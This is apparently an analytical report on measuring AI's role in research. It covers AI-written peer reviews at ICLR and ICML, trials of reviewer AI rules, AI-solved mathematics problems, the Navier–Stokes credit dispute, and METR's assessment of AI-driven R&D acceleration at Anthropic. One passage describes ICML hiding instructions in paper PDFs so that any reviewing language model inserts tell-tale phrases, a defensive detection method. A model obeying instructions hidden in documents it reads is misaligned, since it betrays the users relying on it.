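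AI's role in retractions is difficult to separate from that of paper mills. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026) reports that retracted papers from China and India labeled as computer-generated often also show signs of a paper mill. The paper mill label is also incomplete. Cheng, Yang and Allen (2026), in *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, found 10,409 retracted mill papers in the database up to 2024, fewer than Wiley alone says it retracted on suspicion of coming from mills.

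The median delay before retraction was 550 days for the AI articles Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan studied, almost the same as the 18 months in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, so papers about AI do not seem unusual in this respect. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction* gives about 600 days for "AI-driven" retractions, compared with more than 1,300 in the United States and Japan. But the 600 days seems to come from the records of whole institutions, and the paper gives Sichuan Normal University's delay as between 570 and 640 days in its text and 1,238 in its table. Even a correct figure would be biased downwards, because a paper written with ChatGPT could have been at most about three years old when the data ended in 2025.

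The delay before retraction makes it a poor measure of recent work. If the median delay stays at 550 days, an auditor in early December 2026 will find only about half of the eventual retractions among papers published in early June 2025, and a smaller share among later papers.

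## Measuring AI's effect on peer review

Reviewers help decide which papers appear in the journals and conferences that most audits study, and many reviewers now use language models themselves. Nearly all the evidence on how this affects peer review comes from machine-learning conferences, because few other venues publish their reviews. ICLR publishes them even for papers it rejects.

### How many reviews involve a language model

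*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an early paper by Liang's team, applied the mixture model to peer reviews. To learn what AI-written reviews look like, the team had a language model review old papers using the conferences' instructions to reviewers. The estimated share of AI-written sentences was 6.5% at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023. Three of these conferences also had reviews from before ChatGPT, for which the estimates were 1.6% to 2.4%. The estimated share did not rise significantly in reviews for 15 journals from *Nature*'s publisher.

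The estimates hardly changed when ChatGPT only corrected a review's spelling and grammar, but they rose when it expanded a person's bullet points into a review. They therefore don't show whether the reviewer or the model judged the paper.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share of reviews, rather than sentences, written with AI assistance. The detector GPTZero flagged 17.4% of the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024. It also flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, and subtracting this false-positive rate left an estimate of 15.8%. This is a lower bound, because the team did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

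*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used the mixture model to classify individual reviews, counting a review as LLM-aided if the model estimated that more than 15% of its text was AI-written. By this standard, 26.7% of reviews for ICLR 2025 were LLM-aided, compared with 3.3% of papers. Many of the individual labels are probably wrong, because a single review contains few words on which to base an estimate.

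The best-known figure is for ICLR 2026. Emi reports that Pangram, which makes the detector used, labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21% of about 76,000, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. ICLR 2022 had 13,161 reviews, so the true rate of false "fully AI-generated" labels could still be about 0.02%, but that would explain only about 17 of the 15,899.

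The control rules out mistakes about reviews that people wrote alone, but it contains no reviews that a language model polished or expanded, which are harder to classify. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested a detector that also uses a review's meaning. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, that detector gave very different results from Pangram's.

| Detector | Human-written | AI-refined | AI-generated |
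|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Sem-Detect | 34% | 61% | 5% |

Both detectors found AI involvement in most reviews. Their estimates of how many reviews AI wrote outright differ by a factor of five, and the true number is unknown. The 21% figure is therefore good evidence that AI use was common, but it only weakly supports the claim that a fifth of reviewers let AI judge the papers for them.

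ICLR was similarly cautious about detectors, using them only to choose cases for its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers. It said it would rely on evidence such as hallucinated references or false claims.

AI-written reviews have probably spread beyond conferences since Liang's team's study. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports that AI text became more common between 2022 and 2025 in samples of reviews from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. The detector was trained only on reviews written by one DeepSeek model, so it may miss text from other models.

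### Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews

Russo Latona and colleagues also compared the scores in AI-assisted reviews with those in other reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers could not affect the result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on ICLR's scale of 1 to 10.

They then matched 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none. The matched papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

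The difference in scores would produce about the difference in acceptance that was measured. ICLR 2024 papers had an average of 3.8 reviews, so adding 0.14 to one score raises a paper's average by 0.037. In Sharma and colleagues' statistical model of ICLR decisions, each extra point on the average adds 3.327 to the log-odds of acceptance, so an extra 0.037 would raise the odds by about 13%. Russo Latona and colleagues measured 13.8%. Their result for borderline papers is less certain, because they tested seven groups and the p-value for this one was 0.024.

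Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove differences between reviewers. If lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use ChatGPT, their scores would be higher even if ChatGPT had no effect on the scores. Emi, who also found higher scores in reviews with more AI text, concludes that reviewers are outsourcing their judgment, because using AI only to rephrase their own opinions would leave the average score unchanged. This conclusion holds only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise have given the same scores as everyone else.

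### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Experiments have found that language models often rate their own writing higher than other text, so reviewers who use them might favour papers written with them. The average scores that Sharma and colleagues report for ICLR 2024 and 2025 seem to show this.

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
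| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

An LLM-aided review was worth 0.38 points more to an LLM-aided paper than to a human-written one. To adjust for research area, the team fitted a regression in which *P* is 1 for an LLM-aided paper and *R* is 1 for an LLM-aided review:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (P \times R) + \text{area}$$

The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures the extra kindness to LLM-aided papers. It was 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

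However, the regression still compares different papers. When the team compared reviews of the same paper, using only papers with both kinds of review, the extra leniency shrank to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism to LLM-aided reviews being lenient towards weak papers in general. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. Among papers with a score of 3 or less, LLM-aided reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. Among good papers, the scores barely differed. LLM-aided papers were also more likely to be weak, with about 52% in the lowest group, compared with 28% of human-written papers.

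These figures are enough to produce the remaining gap without any favouritism. If LLM-aided reviews add 0.45 points to papers in the lowest group and nothing to the rest, the apparent extra kindness is

$$0.45 \times (0.52 - 0.28) \approx 0.11$$

But leniency explains less of the original 0.376 than the paper's abstract suggests. Comparing reviews within papers removed most of the gap, even though it does not remove leniency towards weak papers. The part it removed must have come from differences between the papers, or from leaving out papers that had only one kind of review. A small preference for AI-assisted writing also remains possible. Across the four quality groups, the extra kindness towards LLM-aided papers averaged 0.05 points, and each group contained only 29 to 173 such papers.

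Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of papers alone, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested newer models, which did better. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 300 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same medians as the human reviewers gave. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6.

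None of the three models distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but the human scores did. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. Still, the claim that AI reviewers cannot tell good papers from bad ones is out of date.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that area chairs also used LLMs for 49% of the ICLR 2025 metareviews, which summarise the reviews and recommend a decision. Among papers with the same review scores, those with an LLM-aided metareview had 24% higher odds of acceptance. This may be because area chairs who have already decided to accept a paper feel freer to let a model write the explanation. When GPT-4o wrote metareviews itself, it accepted 19% of papers, compared with the 47% that area chairs had accepted.

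The published confidence interval for this result is also too narrow. It runs from 0.204 to 0.224 on the log scale, a margin of 0.01. With about 19,000 submissions in the two years, the margin from a logistic regression could not be below about 0.06. The interval would still exclude zero at that margin, but the estimate is far less precise than the paper reports.

### What reviewers write about

AI could change the criticisms authors receive without changing their scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to label the topic of each sentence in ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. After ChatGPT's release, reviews became longer and focused more on summary and clarity and less on originality and replicability. LLM-assisted reviews also contained more summary and less discussion of originality than other reviews.

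Changes to a conference's review form, such as a new request for a summary, could produce the trend over time. The comparison between assisted and unassisted reviews is less vulnerable to such changes, but the detector looks for reviews that resemble a language model's, and a human review that mostly summarises the paper may resemble one.

Reviews of the same paper may also be becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) used a language model to extract the claims in each review and found that overlap between reviews had risen. Overlap also rose among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so flagged reviews cannot explain the whole increase. Some people who wrote unflagged reviews may have taken their criticisms from a language model and put them in their own words. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models complained more often than people about missing comparisons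 with other methods, while people more often raised computing costs. If many reviewers borrowed a model's criticisms, authors would probably hear the same complaints more often.

### The ICLR 2025 feedback trial

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that advised reviewers at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system could suggest making vague comments more specific, point to parts of the paper that answered the reviewer's questions, or flag unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the organisers saw the advice, and the reviewer could ignore it.

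The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. In total, 22,467 reviews were selected for feedback and 22,364 served as controls. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the others already seemed good enough, and in some cases the feedback failed automatic quality checks. The paper says that less than 8% of the selected reviews received no feedback, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The selected reviews that received no feedback make up less than 8% of all reviews, including the controls.

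Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, but reviewers who revise may be unusually diligent. The randomized comparison gives a much smaller effect of 14 words per review selected for feedback. Dividing by the 84.3% of selected reviews that received it gives about 17 words per review that received feedback.

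Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team chose only reviews that had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows that following the advice helped but doesn't measure how much the average review improved. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial and found tensions as well as benefits.

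Average scores did not change significantly. Of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the controls. The paper concludes that feedback did not substantially change acceptance, but the group sizes imply a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points for the difference. The trial therefore does not rule out a three-point increase, the size that Russo Latona and colleagues found for AI-assisted reviews. It also tested AI feedback on reviews that reviewers had already written, which is very different from using AI to write them.

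### The ICML 2026 trial

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran an experiment on ICML 2026's two rules for reviewers' use of language models. One rule banned the models at every stage of reviewing. The other, the permissive rule, allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess a paper, find its strengths and weaknesses or draft any of the review.

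For 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban, and the organisers respected that choice. Reviewers could also state a preference. The team then randomised some of the papers and reviewers with no objection to either rule.

| | Papers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Authors accepted the permissive rule | Accepted either rule, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one |
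| Assigned to the ban | 1,686 | 1,008 |
| Assigned to the permissive rule | 15,191 | 912 |
| What the team compared | Outcomes of different papers | Reviews of the same paper, for 940 papers |

The two rules led to almost identical decisions and scores for the randomized papers.

| Outcome for papers | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
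| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (standardized) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

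The results were similar among the reviewers who were randomly assigned to a rule. Those under the permissive rule wrote 199 more characters about the same paper than those under the ban, but the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Area chairs saw no difference in quality between the two groups' reviews.

This is strong evidence that the choice of rule made little difference to scores at ICML 2026. The result may not hold for authors who insisted on the ban or reviewers with a firm preference, because the team did not randomize them.

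### Why a trial of rules is not a trial of use

The trial does not measure the effect of using a language model, because some reviewers under the ban used one and some under the permissive rule did not. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive rule. Of the latter, 36.5% reported at least one use that their rule prohibited.

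Pangram's results suggest that far more reviewers broke the ban. It rated only 52.2% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% of those under the permissive rule. The ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, some of which may leave traces that Pangram detects, so the other 47.8% may not all have been violations.

The organisers had also hidden instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in any review it wrote. This caught about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose authors had broken the rule as reviewers. The method worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model that followed the instructions, and then left both phrases in the review.

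Papers under the permissive rule could also have reviewers who were under the ban. The 15,191 papers under the permissive rule would have had about 58,000 reviews in all, but ICML received only about 34,000 reviews under that rule. The remaining 40% or so therefore came from reviewers who were not supposed to use a language model, which made the two groups of papers even more alike.

### Adjusting for non-compliance

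If the rule affects scores only by changing whether reviewers use a language model, an auditor can estimate the effect of use in the same way as for a ban on ChatGPT, by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two rules by the difference in AI use. The 52.2% figure is unsuitable for this calculation because it includes papers whose authors chose the ban. Among the randomized reviewers, Pangram rated 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4% of those under the permissive rule. The permissive rule therefore raised detectable AI use by 12.8 percentage points. The survey implies an increase of 69 points (91.5 − 22.5). For the difference in scores, the two measures give

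$$\frac{0.002}{0.128} \approx 0.016 \qquad \frac{0.002}{0.690} \approx 0.003$$

Both estimates are close to zero, but the division also magnifies the uncertainty. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect of the permissive rule | Effect of use, by survey | Effect of use, by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (randomized reviewers) | 0.002 (−0.07 to 0.07) | 0.003 (−0.10 to 0.10) | 0.02 (−0.6 to 0.6) |
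| Characters per review (randomized reviewers) | 199 (44 to 354) | 290 (60 to 510) | 1,600 (300 to 3,700) |
| Acceptance in percentage points (randomized papers) | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.7) | −1 (−7 to 4) | −2 (−14 to 9) |

For the randomized papers, the human-written share measured by Pangram was 58.8% under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive rule, a difference of 21.8 points. The survey's 69-point difference falls to about 41 points for papers, because only about 60% of the reviews in the permissive group came from reviewers under the permissive rule. The Pangram intervals account for sampling error in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio. The survey intervals account for it only in the outcome, because bias is a bigger problem than sampling error in the survey.

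The survey almost certainly overstates the change in use. Many respondents had chosen their own rule, and people who choose a ban are more likely to obey it. Some respondents may also not have admitted breaking the ban, even anonymously. If Pangram correctly detected AI text in 51.8% of the randomized reviews under the ban, the permissive rule could have raised use by at most 48.2 percentage points, to 100%.

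Pangram probably understates the change, because it cannot detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper. If it missed half of all use under both rules, the true change would be 25.6 percentage points. The change is therefore plausibly between about 13 and 48 percentage points. The 95% interval for the effect of use on scores would then be between ±0.15 and ±0.6 points on a six-point scale.

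The calculation also depends on assumptions that the trial cannot test. The main one is that the rule affects reviews only by changing whether reviewers use AI, not how they use it. This would be false if a reviewer who would have secretly had ChatGPT draft a review under the ban used it only for polishing under the permissive rule. It would also be false for Pangram's measure if reviewers wrote longer reviews because a model helped them understand the paper. The rule would then increase review length without a matching rise in detected use, which may be why Pangram's estimate of 1,600 characters is so large.

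The calculation also assumes that one reviewer's rule does not affect another reviewer's score. But reviewers of the same paper can discuss it, and their scores often move closer together, which would shrink any difference between them. A further assumption, that nobody uses AI only because it is banned, seems safe. Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to reviewers whose AI use depends on the rule, and not to those who would use AI under either rule, who may rely on it most.

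The trial therefore doesn't refute the higher scores that Russo Latona and colleagues found. Their increase of 0.14 points on a scale of 1 to 10 corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's scale of 1 to 6, which is well inside all the intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the trial would have needed 7 to 100 times as many papers with both kinds of reviewer, depending on how much the rule changed reviewers' use of AI.

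The evidence on acceptance is less favourable to the estimate that each AI-assisted review raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points. Pangram's difference of 21.8 points means about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews per paper under the permissive rule. At 3.1 points each, these would have raised the chance of acceptance by about 2.6 points, which is above the trial's upper bound of 1.7. The two studies could still be compatible, because the 3.1-point estimate also has a wide margin of error and the models had changed in the two years between the studies.

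A direct test would randomize the help reviewers get rather than the rule they are under. According to Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS is running such a test with volunteers in 2026. It assigns them to review without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps. Volunteers in the group without AI could still open ChatGPT in another window, so the experiment will also need to measure actual use.

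## Tracing AI's part in the results themselves

Reviewers can usually assess whether a result is right without knowing whether a person or a language model found it. Researchers auditing AI's effect on discovery need that information, but a paper's wording reveals little about who had the ideas.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a result that came from AI, and that 80% of those papers and 70% of the other 950 have LLM-assisted text. A perfect detector of such text would flag 705 papers, of which 40 (5.7%) contain an AI result, barely more than the 5% among all papers.

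Mathematics is the clearest place to look for better evidence. Its open problems have names and known histories, and many recent proofs exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check guarantees that the conclusion follows, whoever found the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be quick. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of one major OpenAI theorem is nine lines long.

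### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then counted resolutions. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The count would mean less if AI mostly found counterexamples, since a computer can sometimes find those by brute search. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

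Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from picking them after seeing which ones AI had solved, but it measures fame rather than difficulty or importance. A conjecture with a distinctive name is easier to count than an unnamed question, and the Riemann hypothesis collects mentions partly because many papers assume it to prove something else. A solution also leads to more papers that mention the problem, so the count has to stop before the wave of solutions began, or a problem could enter the top 100 because AI had solved it.

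ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead. Language models compare the problems in pairs, and a statistical model converts the results into a ranking. The language models include some from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems also solve the problems, so shared biases could favour the kind of problem those systems are good at. By this ranking, OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 solved 90 of the top 500, according to Leech and colleagues. Two very different rankings both show many famous problems being solved, so this pattern is unlikely to result from the choice of ranking.

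The definition of "solved" matters more. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. An auditor could count about 234 problems as solved, or about 335 by including the special cases. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 entries as open with some subcases solved.

Problems also depend on one another, so one advance can add several entries to a count, and 32 resolutions may represent fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs. One theorem in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function and a family of related functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The same theorem rules out Siegel zeros, which was a separate major question. The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results in the release.

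### Comparing 2026 with earlier decades

Ranking problems by their total mentions to date can make the past look less productive than it was. Suppose two problems each had 50 mentions a year from 1992, but one was solved at the end of 1995 and its mentions dropped to ten a year. By the end of 2025 it has 500 mentions, while the problem that stayed open has 1,700. The ranking would therefore leave out many problems solved long ago. Ranking the problems afresh for each year, using only earlier papers, would avoid this.

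Even a severe bias of this kind could not explain the whole difference. Thirty-two resolutions in half a year is a rate of 64 a year, compared with fewer than one a year from 1992 to 2025. If the ranking had missed nine in ten of the earlier resolutions, the recent rate would still be about seven times the earlier one.

A list of problems drawn up in advance gives a baseline much less affected by hindsight. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on rates of discovery from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the 100 open problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. Of 101 entries, 13 have solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, a steady rate of just under two a year. At that rate, about one problem on a list of 100 would be solved in six months. Green has revised the list, and its problems come from a few neighbouring fields, but neither fact could explain the difference between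 one and 32.

The same note, from August 2026, found only three AI-assisted solutions across Green's list and four other well-known lists, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. That conclusion is now out of date, but the note's historical data remain useful.

Longer lists of problems offer more data but less reliable dates. A website tracks the many problems that Paul Erdős left behind, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier, and the site changed their status only when someone rediscovered or verified the solution. Dating solutions by the status change would therefore count some older solutions as new. Solutions to the most famous problems seldom go unnoticed for long, so this should affect djbinder's count less.

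### How much of a solution belongs to AI

The total is good evidence of AI's effect, even if no one works out which proofs to attribute to AI. At the pace of the best earlier year, mathematicians would have resolved about two of the top 100 problems in six months. The other 30 are an excess, like the excess of marker words in abstracts, and nothing else that changed in 2026 comes close to explaining it.

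But an excess caused by AI does not show how much AI contributed to each solution. A model might find the central argument by itself, contribute one essential step to a person's proof, or only write a program to check the proof. If 10 of the 32 solutions were of the first kind, 12 of the second and 10 of the third, the number of "AI results" would be 10, 22 or 32, depending on the definition. djbinder writes that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, resolved the Riemann hypothesis "working with internal Claude models", which could describe many divisions of labour.

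Choosing the problem is also part of the work. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in the summer of 2026, it didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve. If experts had picked those ten from hundreds because they looked promising, the experts would deserve some of the credit. OpenAI gave more information in October, when it reported that it had posed 4,000 problems. Of these, 372 (9%) had results, and about 6% were fully solved.

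Tests that use problems chosen in advance avoid this difficulty. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes one from June 2026, in which 30 mathematicians graded the work of four AI systems on ten problems. Work on seven of the problems received a passing grade. Epoch AI keeps a public list of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed answer, such as finding an elliptic curve of large rank. The list leaves out most theorems, because no short program can tell whether an ordinary proof is right.

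A proof put together by a model can contain ideas that came from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and human mathematicians also build on other people's techniques. The human origin can be traced here because the earlier papers exist, but a technique that someone had only mentioned in conversation would leave no such record.

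### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

That kind of missing trace is central to a dispute over one of the most famous results of 2026. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

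The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), report both sides.

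The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because someone can hear that a method looks promising without seeing any of the work. In mathematics, such a hint can help a great deal, especially if a company is deciding what thousands of agents should try. But people who study the same equations and read the same papers often arrive at the same method independently, and a model trained on those papers might too.

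The published proofs are not enough to determine which of these possibilities is correct. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month. Comparing it with OpenAI's proof could show how similar the methods are, but because it appeared ten weeks later, it is poor evidence of what Buckmaster and Alpöge knew in August.

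OpenAI's private messages and its instructions to the agents should show when and why it chose the method, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's private dated drafts would show how far they had got by then. An outsider would need to know what data went into the model to settle the question about the prompts. OpenAI could also give a neutral description of the problem to a version of the model trained before Buckmaster wrote those prompts. If that version found the same method, the model evidently did not need the hint, though someone might still have given it one.

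Researchers can prepare for such disputes by publishing a hash of each draft, a short code that anyone with the file can compute but that doesn't reveal what the draft says. If a draft later produces the same code, it must have existed when the code was published. This establishes who had an idea by a certain date, but not whether a rival had heard about it.

### What authors declare and what their files show

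Most research lacks both computer-checked proofs and a public quarrel, so an auditor has to rely on routine records.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Uses of AI that the authors admit | Uses they hide, forget or consider trivial |
| Contribution statement | Which person takes responsibility for which task | How much help that person had from AI |
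| Version history | When each passage entered the document | Ideas that came from a chat in another window |
| AI company's logs | Prompts, failed attempts and dates | Work done elsewhere, and whatever the company withholds |

Disclosure statements miss nearly all use of AI in writing. Gray's figures for 2024 imply that only about one in 200 articles written with a language model disclosed it. The figures come from two different databases, but no plausible correction would close the gap between use and disclosure. Compulsory declarations do not solve the problem either. NeurIPS required declarations for all position papers in 2026, but decided that it could not rely on them because so many submissions appeared to break its rules.

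Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate of undisclosed AI use in ideas, proofs or analyses, because these have no equivalent of the marker words used to estimate AI use in writing. An auditor therefore cannot use the disclosure gap for writing to work out how many results came from AI without acknowledgment.

AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they gain from crediting their models. Anthropic wrote that, for one result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, an employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR collected several such statements and warned that they can hide expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and verifying its answers. A count based on companies' announcements may therefore be too high, though one based on authors' disclosures will probably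 be too low.

Contribution statements are more specific. Many journals use a standard list of 14 roles, including conceptualisation, formal analysis and writing. But only people can hold these roles, so a researcher who got the central idea from a chatbot may still appear under conceptualisation. OpenAI described AI's role more clearly for its ten results from the summer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes its explanation that the model found the arguments and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. If journals asked for this information, auditors could distinguish papers where AI found the results from those where it only helped write them up.

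Version histories can show how AI was used in a paper without relying on anyone's description. When NeurIPS sought evidence about 123 suspicious submissions, it asked authors for an online document with its history and three marked versions: one from before any AI use, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no substantive content and that people had checked the result afterwards.

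This test can show whether a language model changed a paper's argument during editing, but it is weak evidence of where the argument came from, because an author can ask a chatbot for an idea and type it into the first version by hand. The request is also hard to reconcile with the conference's own policy, which allowed authors to use AI in the research behind a paper. The first version had to show that they had developed its substantive content independently of AI, so someone who had followed the policy could fail. Honest authors who wrote in a program that keeps no history might also have struggled, although the organisers were willing to consider other evidence.

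For mathematics, the prompts and the model's attempts would be more useful than drafts of the paper. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 problems in its October release, along with compressed summaries of the attempts.

### What METR could learn inside Anthropic

To learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR got access to some of the company's internal records, a kind outsiders rarely see, between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and it held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

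The outcome was Anthropic's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 |
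| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

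Internal data improved METR's estimate by showing when each model had become available to most employees, which let METR include models that the company never released. With public models alone, one could argue that a single new model had caused a jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation.

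Attributing the acceleration to AI was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80%. If progress is *a* times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, AI's contribution, measured in units of the earlier rate, is

$$s\,(a-1)$$

With *s* = 0.8, this is 0.8 if progress has doubled, 0.24 if *a* is 1.3, and 1.6 if *a* is 3. The 80% is a subjective estimate, because no part of Anthropic worked without AI for comparison. Brinsa reports that one researcher credited AI with letting people try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

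Employees' impressions of their own speed are an even weaker guide. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This could be compatible with the company progressing only twice as fast. If staff work took up 55% of the time needed for an advance and waiting for training runs took up the rest, speeding up the staff work 12-fold would halve the total time. People may also misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

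Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR weighed AI against other causes, the part of the assessment that relies most on judgment.

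Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, but it noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

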